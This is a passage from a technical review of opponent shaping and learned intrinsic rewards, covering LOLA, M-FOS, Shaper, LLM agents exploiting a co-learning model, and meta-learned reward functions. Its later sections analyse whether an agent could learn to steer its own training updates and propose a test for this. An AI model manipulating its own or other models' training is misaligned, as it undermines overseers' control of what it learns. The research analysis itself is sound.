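where $\nabla_1\nabla_2V$ is a matrix of second derivatives with a row for each entry of $\theta^1$. In the shaping term, the matrix measures how agent 1's parameters change the direction in which agent 2 learns, and $\nabla_2V^1$ measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2 moves. The dropped term takes the opponent's update as given and adjusts to it. Foerster and colleagues left it out to concentrate on shaping, but *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) put it back and treats it as key to stable learning.

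In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the shaping term is zero. If agent 1 cooperates with probability $p_1$ and agent 2 with probability $p_2$, agent 2 expects

$$V^2=2p_1-p_2-2$$

and its slope with respect to $p_2$ is −1 whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 can change how much agent 2 earns but not which way agent 2 learns.

It gains that influence once it can react to earlier moves. Suppose that agent 1 cooperates with probability $k$ if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects, while agent 2 simply cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. Agent 1 then cooperates in a fraction $kq$ of rounds, and the long-run average rewards are

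$$V^1=2q-kq-2,\qquad V^2=2kq-q-2$$

Agent 2's slope is now $2k-1$, so it learns to cooperate if $k$ is above 1/2. (The game against one's own past move had the same threshold.) A naive agent 1 has a slope of $-q$ with respect to $k$, since returning a favour costs reward, and so it learns to stop reciprocating. With the shaping term, the slope becomes

$$-q+2\eta(2-k)$$

At $q=k=0.5$ this is positive for any $\eta$ above 1/6. A LOLA agent with that much look-ahead would learn to reciprocate even though this lowers its present return, because reciprocating makes the opponent's next update more cooperative.

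In the full experiments, each agent had five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in 81% of cases and averaged −1.06 per round, compared with −1.98 for naive pairs. When both kinds of agent estimated their gradients from sampled games, LOLA still averaged −1.17. When a LOLA agent faced a naive learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the naive learner got −1.54, so both did better than agents in naive pairs.

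Foerster and colleagues also used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins of both colours. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour.

### Where the one-step correction fails

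LOLA's formula needs the opponent's parameters and a derivative through the opponent's learning rule. When Foerster and colleagues estimated the parameters from the opponent's observed moves, the share of own-colour coins picked up dropped to around 60%. The estimates also need a lot of data. *Learning to model other minds*, an OpenAI post by Foerster, Chen and colleagues, lists heavy memory and computing requirements among LOLA's drawbacks, along with instability when the agent has to model its opponent.

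LOLA is also limited by looking only one update ahead. An opponent may need dozens of updates before it cooperates reliably, and LOLA doesn't account for the later ones. The agent looks ahead again after every update, so it can still influence a long series of them, but it cannot plan to give up reward over several updates and recover it later.

LOLA also treats its opponent as a naive learner even when the opponent is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. This can lead to very poor results in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In one version, both drivers lose 100 points if they crash, while every other outcome is worth between −1 and 1. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 in this version, so they must have crashed in most rounds.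 Each drove straight at the other, which would have taught a naive learner to swerve.

Foerster and colleagues tested whether a more sophisticated agent, which differentiates through its opponent's LOLA update, could exploit LOLA. In the prisoner's dilemma, this agent scored −1.17 against LOLA, worse than the −1.04 that LOLA scores against itself. The researchers noted that this didn't rule out exploitation by methods other than gradients.

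### M-FOS: the opponent's training as a game

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, avoided the second derivatives by treating a whole stretch of the opponent's training as one long game. Their method, M-FOS, plays a meta-game in which every step is an episode of the ordinary game. If $\phi^1_t$ and $\phi^2_t$ are the two agents' policies in episode $t$, then

$$\bar s_t=(\phi^1_{t-1},\phi^2_{t-1}),\qquad \bar a_t=\phi^1_t,\qquad \bar r_t=\text{agent 1's return in episode }t$$

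The meta-state is the pair of policies from the last episode, the meta-action is the policy agent 1 uses in the next one, and the meta-reward is the reward agent 1 earns in that episode. Between episodes, the opponent updates its policy with its own algorithm. A neural network called the meta-policy chooses the meta-actions. Its parameters change only at the end of a trial, to increase the sum of the meta-rewards. In the matrix games, a trial contains 100 opponent updates.

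The opponent's learning rule is part of how the meta-game moves from one state to the next, which ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. Credit assignment works like the data term in E-MAML, without differentiating through the update. Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy with either a genetic algorithm or PPO, a standard policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

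M-FOS doesn't require access to the opponent's reward or learning algorithm. But in the matrix games it takes the opponent's policy as a direct input, so only the Coin Game version works from observed behaviour alone.

The table gives average rewards per round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with M-FOS first. M-MAML is a comparison method that learns only a starting policy and then follows ordinary gradient updates.

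| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 / −2.14 | −0.745 / −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03 / −1.02 | −0.73 / −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84 / −1.52 | −0.67 / −1.86 |

The paper's main results use the better of two optimisers, PPO and a genetic algorithm, for each opponent. With that choice, M-FOS exploits all three opponents, including LOLA. But it exploited LOLA only when trained with the genetic algorithm. With PPO, M-FOS and LOLA ended up close to mutual cooperation.

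The naive learner averaged −2.14, although it could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting. Given the payoffs, the two averages imply that it cooperated in about 95% of rounds and M-FOS in about 40%. Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the opponent had become cooperative enough. It then switched back and forth between defecting and an extortion-like policy, under which the opponent does better by cooperating but the extorter gets most of the benefit. The naive learner takes one gradient step per episode, which is too small to reach the best response before M-FOS changes policy again, so its updates kept moving it back and forth.

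To test how much the exploitation depended on the opponent learning slowly, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy in advance and computes a near-perfect response. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, now with a steady extortion policy. A faster learner therefore avoids only some of the exploitation.

Two M-FOS agents cooperated with each other and averaged −1.01. They first trained against naive learners and gradually switched to training against each other, because otherwise the result depended heavily on their initial conditions.

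In the Coin Game, M-FOS scored 44.26 against a PPO learner that scored −24.62. Two M-FOS agents playing each other scored 20.56 each, while two PPO learners scored 4.25 each. The PPO learner facing M-FOS also took a growing share of coins of its own colour as the trial went on, a change that would benefit a shaper.

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) weakened this evidence in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. They found that in the Coin Game, a practised agent can hold back a beginner simply by reaching all the coins first. The current positions of the agents and coins also often show what just happened. In their tests, an agent with no memory exploited naive learners at least as well as their best shaping method did. A lopsided score in this game can therefore come from competence rather than from steering the opponent's updates.

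### Shaper: one memory for playing and for shaping

Khan and colleagues developed Shaper, a simpler version of M-FOS, by asking what a shaping agent has to remember. It needs the history of the current episode to play tit-for-tat or punish a defection. It also needs the history of earlier episodes in the trial, which they call context, to track how the opponent has been changing. M-FOS uses two networks for this, one that plays and one that conditions the player. Shaper uses a single recurrent network whose hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only after the trial. They compare this design to RL².

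Shaper's outer loop is an evolution strategy, which adds random noise to the parameters to make many variants, plays a full trial with each, and moves the parameters towards the variants that earned the most reward. As in population-based training, the method compares whole policies, so it doesn't need to work out which action led to the reward. M-FOS also did much better on Khan and colleagues' grid games with an evolution strategy than with a policy gradient.

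In a prisoner's dilemma with long episodes, Shaper averaged −0.1 per round against naive learners, who averaged −2.8, close to the worst possible score of −3. M-FOS averaged −0.6 and its opponents −2.3. Khan and colleagues froze the trained agents and paired them with newly initialised learners for this test, so Shaper had not just adapted to one particular opponent.

The outcome was much better for the opponent in a more complicated game, where agents first move around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When they meet, the mix of coins each is carrying determines how likely it is to cooperate. Shaper earned 22.44 per episode and its opponent, a naive learner, earned 21.49, whereas two naive learners trained together earned 5.56 each. Shaper in effect chose the opponent's training data by picking up nearly all the coins it could find early in the trial, especially the defect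 coins. This left the opponent with cooperate coins, and because it got some reward while carrying them, it learned to prefer them.

Two tests isolated the role of memory. In the first, the opponent stopped learning after two episodes, after which a shaper should stop trying to influence its learning and exploit it. Shaper averaged −0.8, compared with −1.25 for a version whose memory reset after every episode. The second test used matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if they match while the other wins if they differ. With episodes of only two rounds, Shaper won 0.5 per round and the version with resets won nothing. With episodes of 100 rounds, the two did equally well, so a shaper can learn what it needs to know about its opponent within a single episode if the episode is long enough.

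### Several learners at once

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended Shaper to games with three to five players. All the naive learners updated after each episode, and a trial lasted 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds each. A single shaper exploited its co-players in every three-player game. It had less effect with more players, and it struggled most in games where nobody benefited unless a majority cooperated, such as a hunt that needs most of the group.

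In the multi-player prisoner's dilemma, total welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. With a larger share, the shapers exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. Adding shapers did improve welfare in a game where one person clearing the snow is enough for everybody, partly because the shapers could settle on which naive learner would do the work.

A planner that controls incentives can also steer a group of learners. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the planner adds small incentives to the agents' rewards, and the agents learn from the altered rewards. The method, MetaGrad, calculates how the incentives change the agents' updates and adjusts the incentives based on the results of the next episode, which the updated agents play. Like LOLA, it takes a gradient through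 other learners' updates, but the planner changes their rewards instead of playing against them.

Their simplest game shows why the return has to extend past the update. Five agents are in a room, and an agent that leaves through the door gets 10 points, but the door opens only if two others pull a lever, which loses each of them 1 point. A bonus slightly above 1 point would make pulling the lever worthwhile. MetaGrad found this solution and reached the best possible total of about 26. A planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning mostly failed, because it receives the return of a single episode, and the bonuses it gives in that episode affect the agents' behaviour only after they have learned from them. Yang, Wang and colleagues point out that such a planner could succeed only by luck, if it happened to repeat a bonus that had already worked. One run in eight succeeded, with the same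 random seed they had used to tune the settings.

The difference was smaller in a simulated economy with taxes. Agents there earn something under any tax policy, so even an ordinary planner gets a delayed signal about how they have changed. MetaGrad also looked only one agent update ahead. When it started with agents that had already learned to trade without taxes, it quickly raised its score by taxing high earners until incomes were nearly equal. Productivity then collapsed as the agents learned that earning more didn't benefit them, and MetaGrad had to find a different policy. A planner that looked further ahead might have avoided this.

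### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) was the first paper to test whether language models can shape each other's learning. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters. In each round, a model read a description of the game and answered with a single token, such as "C" or "D", with a penalty for any other answer. Training used PPO and changed only a small set of added weights.

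In the method Garcia Segura and colleagues call ShapeLLM, the naive learner's prompt contains the rules and the moves of the last round, and the learner updates after each episode of 20 rounds. The shaper's prompt also contains a running count of how often each outcome has occurred since the start of the trial, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". This count serves the same purpose as Shaper's hidden state. A trial has five episodes, each played as five parallel games, so the naive learner's weights change several times while the shaper's stay the same. The shaper then updates its own weights to increase its total reward over the whole trial.

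After training, each pair played 100 games. The payoffs differ from those in the earlier experiments. In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 3, mutual defection 1, defecting alone 4 and cooperating alone 0.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper / naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 / 1.00 | 3.96 / 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 / 0.03 | 0.99 / −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.98 / 1.01 |
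| Stag hunt | 1.30 / 1.30 | 3.96 / 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with altered payoff | 1.00 / 1.00 | 5.88 / 2.86 |

In Chicken, the shaper soon learned to drive straight nearly all the time, and its opponent learned to swerve. Swerving is the best reply to a driver who goes straight, so this outcome is stable. Two naive learners also ended up with one going straight and the other swerving, but which one got the better role varied from run to run.

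The prisoner's dilemma result can't be explained that way. The averages imply that the naive learner cooperated in over 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%. The naive learner could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, instead of 0.10, and it was still training as the exploitation grew. This may be because a model that almost always cooperates rarely defects, so its updates contain little evidence that defecting is better. In the simplest policy gradient, the push away from an action chosen with probability $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but 0.0025 at $p=0.9975$. Garcia Segura and colleagues don't test this explanation, but if it is right, a naive learner that explored more would be harder to exploit.

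During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. The shaper's return covers only one trial, but the description suggests that the same opponent kept learning from one trial to the next. If so, the outer loop never gave credit for the whole sequence, and each phase was a response to the opponent's behavior at the time rather than a step in a long-term plan.

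Shaping led to cooperation in both games, but only the prisoner's dilemma required a change to the payoffs. In the stag hunt, both players earn 4 if both hunt the stag, and hunting hare is safer but earns less. Naive pairs settled on hare in 90% of runs, while pairs with a shaper settled on stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, so that it no longer gained by defecting against a cooperator. The naive learner kept its original payoffs and still learned to cooperate. Shaping can therefore lead to cooperation when that is already in the shaper's interest, but with the original prisoner's dilemma payoffs the same method led to exploitation.

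Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper won simply because it had more information. They gave one of two naive learners a running count of outcomes that reset after each episode. This learner gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. It seemed to gain in Chicken, scoring 2.60 against 1.38, but when they changed the opponent's action labels, which also changed its initial habits, the better-informed player got 1.00 and its opponent 3.00. Extra information within an episode is therefore not enough to explain the shaper's advantage. The shaper also has a memory and a return that both span the whole trial, and the test doesn't separate their effects.

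Garcia Segura and colleagues also varied the prompts and the opponent's initial tendency to cooperate, and the shaper won each time. But they trained a new shaper for each of these opponents and adjusted its learning rate and other settings to suit the game and sometimes the opponent. In the main prisoner's dilemma experiment, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of its opponent's. They evaluated each shaper with the opponent it had trained alongside, so the results don't show that a trained model could exploit a learner it had never met. Khan and colleagues did show this for Shaper. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that larger models, free conversation and less clear-cut games remain untested.

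### Learning-aware gradients and inference within a game

Newer methods try to make shaping more accurate or to do without a separate outer loop. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) derived a policy gradient for agents whose co-players learn between episodes. They describe it as the first such gradient that is both unbiased and free of higher derivatives. It accounts for the fact that a co-player learns from several noisy games at once, so any one game only partly determines the co-player's next update. Khan and colleagues had handled this less formally, by averaging Shaper's memory over all parallel games. Meulemans and colleagues also gave their agents efficient sequence models, which can process very long records of past play, because such records contain evidence of how a co-player has been learning.

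*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes an agent that predicts how its co-player will react within a single game. The agent is a sequence model that first learns to predict moves and rewards from 200,000 prisoner's dilemma games of 100 rounds each, played between random players. To choose a move, it simulates the next 15 rounds with its own predictions, estimates how well each option turns out, and shifts its choice towards the better ones. The simulated co-player responds to the agent's moves, so the estimate for each move includes the effects of the response it provokes. In this way, the agent can influence a co-player that adapts in context without changing either player's parameters.

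This agent influences its own later training, because in each phase it plays 20,000 new games and then retrains on them together with the older ones. But its estimates extend only 15 rounds ahead, so they don't account for what the model will learn from a move in the next phase.

### From steering others to steering oneself

The credit mechanism in these experiments doesn't depend on whose parameters change. RL² and LaMer showed it working only for changes in memory, but M-FOS and Shaper showed it working for changes in parameters over many consecutive updates. ShapeLLM suggests that it also works for a small language model.

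But a shaper's own parameters stay fixed throughout the trial. Its opponent's updates are part of its environment, and learning to exploit them is fundamentally the same as learning to exploit any other feature of that environment. The shaper's own update comes only after the trial and, as with RL², the trial's return does not reward it for influencing that update. An agent could therefore learn to steer others very well without developing any tendency to steer its own training.

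Steering oneself is also harder in one respect, because the agent's own updates could remove the strategy before it brings any benefit. A shaper that gives up reward early in a trial still has the same policy when the benefit arrives. If it also made an ordinary update after every episode, each sacrifice would lower that episode's return and make the next sacrifice less likely, just as the inner loop trained away cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' game.

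M-MAML is a partial exception, because its parameters do change during the trial. Its outer loop searches for the starting policy that will earn the most over 100 updates by both players. The policies it found were close to tit-for-tat. Against a naive learner, M-MAML averaged −1.25 and its opponent −1.28, much better than two naive learners do against each other. So an outer loop can choose a starting policy partly for how that policy's own updates will go. But Lu and colleagues didn't separate this from the effect on the opponent, which would require a comparison in which only the opponent learned.

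An agent that steers others can also indirectly change its own training. ShapeLLM's shaper computes its update from games against an opponent that it has already influenced, so its behaviour early in a trial affects the data it learns from at the end. The trial return doesn't reward the shaper for this effect, which would also occur between deployed models that keep training on their interactions with each other. Researchers could test whether an agent would learn to use this effect by letting the shaper update its own parameters halfway through a trial and comparing a return that stops at that update with one that continues past it.

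## Can the reward signal used in later updates itself be learned?

In the lever game, MetaGrad's planner steered five agents by adding small bonuses to their rewards. An outer loop can similarly learn a reward function for a single agent to train on. The outer loop evaluates this function by how much of the task's real reward the agent then earns.

Researchers call the task's own reward extrinsic and the added signal intrinsic. An intrinsic reward can help because an agent has limited experience. If a robot chef gets a rating only when its owner eats, a small reward for tasting the sauce gives it something to learn from sooner. Engineers usually write such rewards by hand, and a badly chosen one can draw the agent away from the task. In 2009 Satinder Singh and colleagues proposed searching for the best intrinsic reward instead, but they searched exhaustively, which works only for very simple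 reward functions.

### From a reward to a later return

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced the search with a gradient. The policy has parameters $\theta$, and the intrinsic reward $r_\eta$ has its own parameters $\eta$. The policy trains on the sum of both rewards, with a weight $\lambda$ on the intrinsic one. For one recorded action, the update is

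$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{i-t}\big(r_i+\lambda\,r_\eta(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

where $r_i$ is the extrinsic reward. The outer loop changes $\eta$ only to raise the extrinsic return $J^{\text{ex}}$ of the updated policy. But $\eta$ doesn't appear in that return directly. It changes the update, the update changes the policy, and the policy changes the return. The chain rule follows the same route:

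$$\nabla_\eta J^{\text{ex}}(\theta')=(\nabla_\eta\theta')^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta'}J^{\text{ex}}(\theta')$$

In the update, only the intrinsic rewards contain $\eta$, so the derivative of everything else is zero. Putting the pieces together gives

$$\nabla_\eta J^{\text{ex}}=\alpha\lambda\Big(\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{i-t}\,\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i,a_i)\Big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta'}J^{\text{ex}}(\theta')\Big]$$

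If making the action more likely would also raise the extrinsic return, the bracket is positive and the outer loop increases the intrinsic rewards that follow the action. Otherwise it lowers them. Strictly, the second factor in the bracket requires a new episode with the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues save data by reusing the old episode and correcting for the difference between the old and new probabilities of each action.

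On the three-arm slot machine, let the learned reward be a single number $\eta$, a bonus for testing an unknown arm on the first pull. The inner learner is myopic and tests with probability $p$. With $\lambda=1$, its average update is

$$\alpha\,p(1-p)(\eta-0.1)$$

so it moves away from testing until the bonus exceeds 0.1. If $p'$ is the probability of testing after the update, the outer gradient on the bonus is

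$$\alpha\,p(1-p)\;p'(1-p')\;s$$

where $s$ is the difference that testing makes to the reward the outer loop counts. If it counts only the first pull, $s$ is −0.1 and the bonus falls. If it counts both pulls, $s$ is 0.3, so the bonus rises past 0.1 and the learner starts to test. The learner is equally myopic in both cases. Only the horizon of the outer loop has changed.

### A reward learned alongside the policy

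In the 2018 experiments, the policy and the reward function trained together on one task. Zheng and colleagues added learned rewards to A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, on 15 Atari games. The augmented agents beat plain A2C on all 15, and by more than 10% on nine of them, with scores measured relative to human performance. On 13 games, they also beat an agent that received a constant bonus for staying alive.

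The comparison is somewhat biased towards the learned reward. Zheng and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings for the augmented agents and plotted the best results, while A2C kept its default settings. They also chose the size of the survival bonus using just two games.

They did no such per-task tuning in their tests on five simulated robots. To make these tasks harder, they gave the accumulated extrinsic reward only every 20 steps. The learned reward improved on plain PPO for four of the robots and did worse on the fifth, a four-legged "ant".

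In a further test on the robots, the policy learned from the intrinsic reward alone. It did about as well as with both rewards on three of the five tasks, worse on one and better on one. The learned reward therefore contained enough information about the task to train a policy that received no extrinsic reward.

This version of the method looks only one update ahead and scores the updated policy by its return within an episode. Like the outer loop that counts only the first pull, this scoring does not favor rewarding an agent for a bad episode that would improve later ones.

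### A reward for a whole lifetime

The follow-up, *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019), scores the learned intrinsic reward function by the extrinsic return over an agent's lifetime, which spans all of its training. Each lifetime starts with a new, random policy, and only the reward function carries over to the next. The policy trains on the intrinsic reward alone.

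The reward function is a recurrent network that takes the agent's whole history as input, including earlier episodes, so it can reward the first visit to a place but not later ones. The policy retains information from earlier episodes only through its parameters.

If $\theta_t$ is the policy's parameters at step $t$ and $G_t^{\text{life}}$ is the extrinsic return from there to the end of the lifetime, the meta-gradient is

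$$\nabla_\eta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[G_t^{\text{life}}\;\nabla_{\theta_t}\log\pi_{\theta_t}(a_t\mid s_t)\;\nabla_\eta\theta_t\Big]$$

This has the form of the RL² gradient, with the policy's parameters in place of the contents of memory.

One test world is a small room with three objects, A, B and C. Reaching any of them ends the episode. Their rewards stay fixed during a lifetime of 50 episodes but change between lifetimes. The reward ranges from −1 to 1 for A, from −0.5 to 0 for B, and from 0 to 0.5 for C. Going to A for the first time yields 0 on average, which is 0.25 less than going to C. But an agent that knows the rewards of both A and C can choose the better one and get about 0.40 per episode on average. Trying A therefore loses 0.25 once, on average, and gains about 0.15 in each later episode, so the agent recovers the loss within two more episodes.

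The learned intrinsic reward led new agents to make this investment. In one lifetime, where A was worth 0.2 and C was worth 0.1, the reward favoured A in the first episode, C in the second, and A again from the third onward. It discouraged visits to B throughout. The agents performed almost as well as a hand-written strategy that tries A, then C, and then sticks with the better one.

In another world, the agent had to find an invisible goal somewhere in four rooms. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new places until it found the goal and then to return there without exploring further. New agents learned faster with this reward than with the extrinsic reward or a standard bonus for rarely visited places. That bonus and a hand-designed curiosity reward both kept agents exploring after they had found the goal. In a third world, the agent had to collect a key before it could open any box.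 Agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box, while the learned reward led to near-optimal exploration.

The clearest case of the intrinsic reward preparing the agent for later updates came from a version of the room in which A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the intrinsic reward turned negative for the agent's current best choice. This made the policy less settled just before the change, and the agent then recovered faster than the baselines. The reward function favoured behaviour that was worse at the time because it made the next few updates more effective.

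These baselines carried nothing over from earlier lifetimes, so the learned reward had an advantage. A fairer comparison is with RL² and MAML, which also learned from many lifetimes. RL² did better overall because its agents could already navigate the room, while an agent with the learned reward started from a random policy. That agent eventually performed about as well as RL², and it outperformed MAML.

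The learned reward had the advantage when the learner changed. When Zheng and colleagues reversed the controls (left meant right and up meant down) or added diagonal moves, the same reward function still trained new agents successfully. It also worked for Q-learning agents, although it had been trained with a different algorithm. RL² and MAML did poorly with reversed controls because their policies had stored how to act, while the reward function captured the goal, which had not changed. All of these transfer tests took place in the same small room, so they provide little evidence about transfer to a different task.

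### What a short outer gradient misses

A full meta-gradient has to follow the effect of $\eta$ through every update in the lifetime:

$$\nabla_\eta\theta_t=\sum_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\partial\theta_t}{\partial\theta_k}\,\frac{\partial\theta_k}{\partial\eta}$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the policy after update $k$, and the last factor is the direct effect of the intrinsic reward on that update. A lifetime can contain thousands of updates, so computing the whole sum is infeasible. In 2019, Zheng and colleagues cut it off after five updates, and the 2018 method in effect keeps only one term.

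Five updates cover little experience. In the room with three objects, each update used four steps of play. To compensate, Zheng and colleagues trained a second network to predict the extrinsic reward still to come in the lifetime. Its predictions make it possible to credit an action inside the five-update window for consequences that come long afterwards, and they found this network crucial for learning across episodes.

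The prediction doesn't restore the gradient terms that truncation removes. If a reward for careful chopping changes the chef's parameters today, but the change first affects its behaviour in a kitchen it enters fifty updates later, the truncated gradient doesn't credit the reward function for that effect, so truncation favours signals that change behaviour soon.

The discount is another limit. Zheng and colleagues discounted extrinsic reward by 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37 and one 500 steps away has less than 0.01, while a lifetime in the four-room world could last 20,000 steps. The discount may be why the intrinsic reward began to change only a few episodes before each swap, though they didn't test that explanation.

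Even so, replacing the lifetime return with the return of a single episode lowered performance in three of the four worlds. The exception was the search for the invisible goal. In the other three, a useful exploratory episode could end with a negative reward, and an episodic objective penalises the reward function for encouraging such episodes.

Other kinds of meta-learning show that the distortion can be large. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and Liao (2018) tuned learning rates with an outer loop, which chose rates several orders of magnitude too small when its horizon was 100 steps. A small learning rate reduces noise immediately, but a larger one makes more progress over a long run. *Online Hyperparameter Meta-Learning with Hypergradient Distillation* (2021) found that training generally converged better when the outer gradient gave more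 weight to distant steps.

Learning rates may be unusually prone to bias from short outer gradients. *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (2021) points out that several methods with a one-step outer gradient showed no significant bias when they learned other kinds of settings. It suggests that a learning rate changes how fast training approaches a solution but not the solution itself, which makes short-term speed a misleading guide. A learned reward can change both the speed and the solution. A reward for reaching the right object changes the final policy, and a short outer gradient might learn it well. A temporary exploration bonus mainly affects how training reaches the final policy, so it seems more vulnerable to the bias.

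*An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* cites work showing that differentiating through many updates makes the objective very uneven, so a small change in $\eta$ can produce a large, erratic change in the result.

### Treating the learner as an environment

An outer loop can train the reward function without computing the long derivative through the learner's updates. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) treats the reward function as an agent whose actions are the rewards it gives the learner. The learner and its updates are part of this agent's environment, much as an opponent's learning was for M-FOS. PPO trains the reward function to increase the extrinsic return over the learner's whole lifetime.

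This black-box approach needs no truncation, and the learner can use any algorithm. It is probably noisier than a meta-gradient, which calculates how a reward changed the update, because it must find by trial which rewards helped. Pappalardo and colleagues don't compare the two methods numerically. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) remark that comparisons between ways of meta-learning such algorithms had been severely lacking.

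Pappalardo and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. Each new policy had eight episodes, or 4,000 steps, to learn. At test time the extrinsic reward was sparse. The policy received a reward for success, which was larger if it succeeded sooner, and a small penalty at the end of a failed episode.

Policies trained directly on this sparse reward made little or no progress. Policies trained on the learned reward succeeded more often on all three tasks, even compared with policies trained on a hand-designed reward for partial progress. The results were just as good for starting and goal positions that were not used to train the reward function.

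However, the outer loop used the hand-designed reward when training the learned reward function. The experiment therefore shows that a learned reward can carry detailed guidance into a setting with only sparse feedback, but not that the outer loop could have learned this guidance from sparse feedback alone.

Transfer to other kinds of task was weaker. After training on ten kinds, such as opening a window, the reward function still helped random policies improve on five new kinds, but their success rates were much lower. Pappalardo and colleagues also trained only three reward functions per experiment because of the computation required. Each lifetime had eight episodes, so their results don't show whether the black-box method would find signals that take hundreds of updates to improve a policy.

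### From learned rewards to learned update rules

The reward is only one input to an update, and an outer loop can also learn other parts of the update rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient, a method that learns both what an agent should predict and how it should use those predictions to update itself. The method trained only on toy environments, but the rule it produced also worked on Atari games. The rule included its own substitute for a value function, the estimate of future reward that most reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on.

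Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) describe a much larger successor, DiscoRL. A neural network called the meta-network uses an agent's predictions and rewards to define the loss that the agent's next update will reduce. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance. Many agents learn in different environments with the same meta-network, and a meta-gradient adjusts it to improve their performance. The discovered predictions contained information about the future, such as upcoming large rewards and how random the policy would soon become.

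One version of the rule, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari games. Disco103 added two sets of environments, and Oh and colleagues tested both versions on games not used to discover either, including NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL outperformed or matched the leading rules on several benchmarks, and that it improved with more varied environments. It also worked for agents much larger than those used to discover it. The rule transferred far more broadly than Zheng and colleagues could show with one small room.

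DiscoRL also operated at a very different scale. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that the agents in its training had lifetimes of 20 to 200 million steps, and that discovering Disco103 took 2,048 specialised processors 60 hours. Gaspard repeated the procedure with little compute, replacing the human-designed games with 16 games generated by random neural networks. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games but did worse than DQN, a standard hand-written algorithm, on most of them.

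Gaspard also tested Disco103 with small agents on six human-designed games. It beat DQN on two and lost on four. This is weak evidence against the original claims because these agents were very unlike the ones DiscoRL was built for. But it suggests that the rule's advantage depends on the learner and its settings.

A learned update rule doesn't make an agent good at steering other learners. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained Disco103 agents alongside partners that were also learning. They attribute part of the agents' behaviour to the rule's failure to account for how one agent's update changes its partner's next update, an effect that LOLA's shaping term is designed to capture. In a short navigation experiment, the team's return rose by 1.07, but the Disco103 agent did 0.12 worse than before when paired with its partner's original,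 untrained policy. The team therefore did not improve because that agent had become more skilled on its own.

### Who shapes the updates

In all of these systems, the outer loop, not the acting policy, sets the reward or rule used in the learner's updates. In the lifetime meta-gradient, the first two factors, $G_t^{\text{life}}$ and $\nabla_{\theta_t}\log\pi_{\theta_t}$, would credit an action for reward in later episodes if the algorithm applied them to the policy. The third factor, $\nabla_\eta\theta_t$, turns that credit into a change in the reward function instead. The policy's update counts only the intrinsic reward it collects before the episode ends.

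Yet the agents behave as if they were trying to improve their later learning. Someone who watched only their actions might conclude that the policy was planning across updates, when it was following a learned reward that already favored such behavior.

A learned reward can still give the policy some influence over its own updates. The reward function in the lifetime experiments takes the agent's history as input, so an early action can change the intrinsic reward for a later one. The policy's return within an episode includes that effect, so training could favour actions that lead to more intrinsic reward whether or not they help with the task. Zheng and colleagues don't report this, and their outer loop would penalise it wherever it lowered extrinsic return during training.

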